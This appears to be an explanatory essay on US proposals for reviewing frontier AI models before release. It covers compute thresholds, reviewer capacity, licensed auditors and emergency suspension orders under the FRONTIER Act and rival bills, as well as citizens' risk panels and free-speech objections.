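The threshold is a weaker part of the plan, and *Certified Safe* names it as one of five main challenges. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as a much smaller version of o1, a model that had learned to reason before answering. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A filter set at that level would have let it through without review.

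An agency could instead give every new model a quick capability test and fully review only those that beat a fixed baseline. The test would still miss some dangerous models. For example, if 4 of 52 models a year are seriously dangerous and the test catches 90 percent of them, one dangerous model would skip review about every two and a half years. Spot checks would help very little, since fully reviewing a random tenth of the models below the baseline would catch one of these misses about every 25 years.

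### How many reviewers the government would need

Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the average number of models under review as L = λW, where λ is the average number arriving per week and W is the average number of weeks each one spends under review. If six developers each release a model every six weeks, one arrives per week. A 30-day review takes about 4.3 weeks, so an average of about 4.3 models are under review at once. If a threshold sends only one model in five to review, the average falls to about 0.9.

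The assumed pace is realistic for a fast developer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, or about one model every nine weeks. The pace would have been about one every six weeks if the company had not shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Other developers may be slower, which would shorten the queue.

An average of 4.3 may require more than five teams. If each team handles one model at a time, four teams can finish only 0.93 reviews a week, so the backlog grows by three or four models a year. Five teams can keep up, but if releases arrive at random, each model waits an average of about two weeks for a free team, which brings the total time to more than six weeks. A sixth team cuts the wait to about three days.

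With the one-in-five filter, a single team could barely keep up, and the average wait would be 13 weeks because releases sometimes come close together. Two teams would cut the wait to about four days. An agency therefore needs some spare capacity, even though its staff will sometimes appear to have too little to do.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton, who wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million. If CAISI spent its whole budget on 52 reviews, it would have about $290,000 for each. With the filter, it would have about $1.4 million for each, close to the hypothetical $1.5 million used earlier to find the break-even number. A $100 million budget would provide about $1.9 million per review without the filter. The government currently has neither a good filter nor a much larger budget, but on these figures, either one would allow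 it to review frontier models properly.

### Private auditors and an emergency brake

The FRONTIER Act would mostly avoid a queue by letting developers release models without waiting for a verdict. Under the July text, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each large developer would write its own. Large developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an auditor, called an independent verification organisation. The auditor would propose its own test methods, and the department would license the auditor only if it judged those methods adequate.

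The auditor would report at least every six months on the developer's releases and its internal use of its models. If the auditor recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor another seven to say whether the response was good enough. The requirement for outside audits builds on an Illinois bill, SB 315, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

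The bill has a separate procedure for emergencies. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model immediately with a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger is too urgent to allow it.

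The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which it can see all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings. Every order must state what would end it.

These safeguards would have addressed several complaints about the Fable 5 directive. The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A developer could therefore lose access to its own market for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence, compared with the 18 days that the controls on Fable 5 lasted.

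A larger gap, according to Sexton, is that the July text never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Auditors might also approve their clients without real scrutiny, because those clients pay them. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, replies that auditors would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences for bad work.

The threat of losing a licence may be a weak deterrent. Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth $10 million by reporting a serious weakness, and would lose $50 million if the government took away its licence. It gains by keeping quiet if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. Catastrophes are rare, so a bad audit could easily go unnoticed for years. The bill also lets officials order a new assessment at any time to see whether they get the same result, which is a better check. They could strengthen it by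 assigning auditors to developers, so that auditors didn't have to please developers to get work.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an earlier, voluntary version of this idea. Developers who accepted oversight from one of several competing private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This gives careful developers a reason to join, but a reckless one could stay out and risk being sued. The FRONTIER Act makes auditing compulsory and gives the legal protection to auditors instead, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

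### Mandatory vetting and the bills in Congress

Sexton would require an independent decision before each launch on whether the model is safe to release. Either CAISI or licensed auditors could make it. CAISI could get classified information more easily, and it would be clear who was responsible. But government agencies can be slow, and the White House could interfere with a decision made inside the executive branch. Sexton therefore wants decisions to expire after a set time and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first.

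Two newer bills come closer to this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act that has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release and use private auditors. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal use and release. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities.

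The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. If developers released one model a week, they would release about 78 before those measures applied.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act is much less demanding. It would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, but developers would not need the agency's approval, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The agency would have about three models on hand at any time. It could warn a developer, but the developer would not have to act on the warning.

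Congress had passed none of these bills by December 4, 2026:

- **FRONTIER Act:** House leaders sent the original to committee on July 23, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, is still in talks with Trahan but has not formally joined the new version.
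- **SAFE AI Act:** This is a discussion draft, and the only one of the three newest bills with formal backing from both parties.
- **MONITOR Act:** Schiff has introduced it in the Senate.
- **Bipartisan Senate draft:** Negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. By September 29 bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
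- **Warner's AI safety bill:** A Republican objection blocked it in the Senate at the end of September. Warner promised to keep pushing, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Rules for the developer as a whole

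Regulators of banks and insurers often supervise a company instead of approving each product. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the same approach for the five to ten American firms at the AI frontier, which would be identified by their research spending. The rules could then cover things that a check on a finished model would miss, such as how the company protects secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

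This approach avoids both the queue and the need to count training computation. It would also cover a small but powerful model like o1-mini, because a large company built it. It would not cover a powerful model from a small company, although that matters less while frontier models remain very expensive to develop.

Good company procedures don't guarantee that a particular model is safe. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released the models before and after it, all within about three months and under the same management. A supervisor who checked only the company's procedures could have approved those procedures without learning that one model behaved worse. Supervising the developer therefore works better alongside tests of its riskiest models than in place of them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act similarly combines criteria for models and developers, using computation to define a frontier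 model and company size to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

### Citizens' panels that set the acceptable risk

Under any of these designs, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is, and leaves auditors to make that comparison.

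Two honest auditors could easily disagree. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, an expected loss of ten lives. An auditor who values each life at $10 million would put the expected loss at $100 million and pass the model. Another might refuse to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of so many deaths, however large the benefits. Technical expertise doesn't settle their disagreement, because it is about values.

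A citizens' panel could hear from security experts, hospitals and developers, then set the highest acceptable chance of a disaster of a given size. Specialists would work out which capabilities could push a model over that limit, as Koessler and colleagues propose for risk thresholds set by regulators. The panel wouldn't need to see dangerous technical details, and because it would set the limit once for all models, its work wouldn't delay individual releases. Officials could give the same question to three separate panels and use the middle answer, so that one unusual group couldn't decide the outcome.

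Nobody appears to have tried this for frontier AI. The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides for panels, but they would consist of experts and would only advise on auditors' licences. The main difficulty is again that risk estimates are unreliable. A panel might choose a limit of 1 in 100,000 when nobody can tell whether a model's true risk is ten times higher or lower. Specialists could still learn from the limit how cautious the public wants them to be, and use that to decide how much safety margin to add.

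### The four tests

| Design | Legitimacy | Speed | Protection from capture | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, then approval | Fairly good, if the regulator publishes reasons | Good for most models, slower for the rest | Mixed, since the regulator negotiates test plans with each developer | Good for the filter, less certain for the review |
| Licensed auditors | Mixed, since developers pay them | Good | Weak without repeat audits | Uncertain, since methods differ |
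| Mandatory federal vetting | Mixed, since few people trust the government on AI | Depends heavily on staff | Weak against political pressure | Good, with published standards |
| Rules for the developer | Mixed, since outsiders see little of the supervision | Good | Mixed, since a few firms gain from weakening the rule | Good among large firms |
| Citizens' panel sets the risk | Potentially the best, but untested | Slow once, then no added delay | Depends on who runs the panel | Good for the limit, less certain for its use |

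These ratings are judgements, because no country has run any of the five designs on frontier models long enough to measure the results. The legitimacy column relies partly on Anthropic's survey, in which Americans trusted independent experts far more than the federal government or AI companies. People who trust independent experts may not trust an auditor paid by a developer as much. The July text would make developers publish audit reports but would let them remove trade secrets and security details, which may be the parts outsiders most want to check.

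Competing auditors are the least certain to give consistent verdicts, but their differences could be useful. If one government laboratory tests every model, a flaw in its tests affects every verdict. Two auditors with different methods are less likely to miss the same danger. The government could have both auditors examine a few of the same models each year, then measure how often they agree and investigate when they don't.

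### Updates, open weights and foreign models

An approval rule needs to define what counts as a new model. Ball noted in 2025 that developers were changing their models' weights almost weekly. If each of six developers sent every weekly update to a 30-day review, about 26 models would be under review at once, and each developer would finish four more updates before getting a decision on the first. If no update counted as a new model, a developer could make an approved model much more capable through small changes without another review.

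The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in a model's deployment that is large enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include publishing the model's weights or adding a feature. The definition is somewhat circular, since the developer has to judge the risk to find out whether it must assess it, though the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. A practical rule would let minor updates through but require a new review if a model scored a set amount higher than the last version that reviewers examined.

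An emergency order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The government could reasonably require full approval for a highly capable open model even if it let developers release similar hosted models after a quick test.

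An American law can stop a foreign company from selling access in the United States, but it can't easily stop people from downloading open models from a server abroad. A strict rule at home might push users towards foreign models that nobody has checked. This weakens the case for holding back an American model that is no more dangerous than a foreign one already available for download, but not the case for reviewing a model that is well ahead of all others, because no foreign substitute exists yet.

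### The free-speech objection

American developers could also argue that an approval requirement violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, since publishing code may communicate an idea and people use AI models to write. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine this argument through an encryption case. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as an academic project and needed a government licence to export it. He argued that the requirement restricted academic expression, and a federal district court agreed that software could be speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program meant for computers instead of people. The dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

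Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with a model, but not its weights. They expect approval rules to survive even if courts treat models as speech, because the procedure would give developers enough legal protection. They expect a law that classified AI research as secret to be much harder to defend in court, since the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

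This reply is fairly convincing for an agency that tests whether a model can break into computer networks. It would be much weaker if the agency tested for political opinions, as China's regulator does. Open weights are also a harder case than hosted models, because researchers publish them partly so others can study and build on their work.

Mark and Scher are more worried about speed. They believe that an agency would need clear authority from Congress and that the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. But a law that removed too many procedures to save time could lose the protections that make approval acceptable to courts. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and required prompt review by a judge. If courts applied that standard to AI models, the FRONTIER Act's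 45-day orders might be vulnerable, because a developer generally could not challenge one in court until a final order replaced it.
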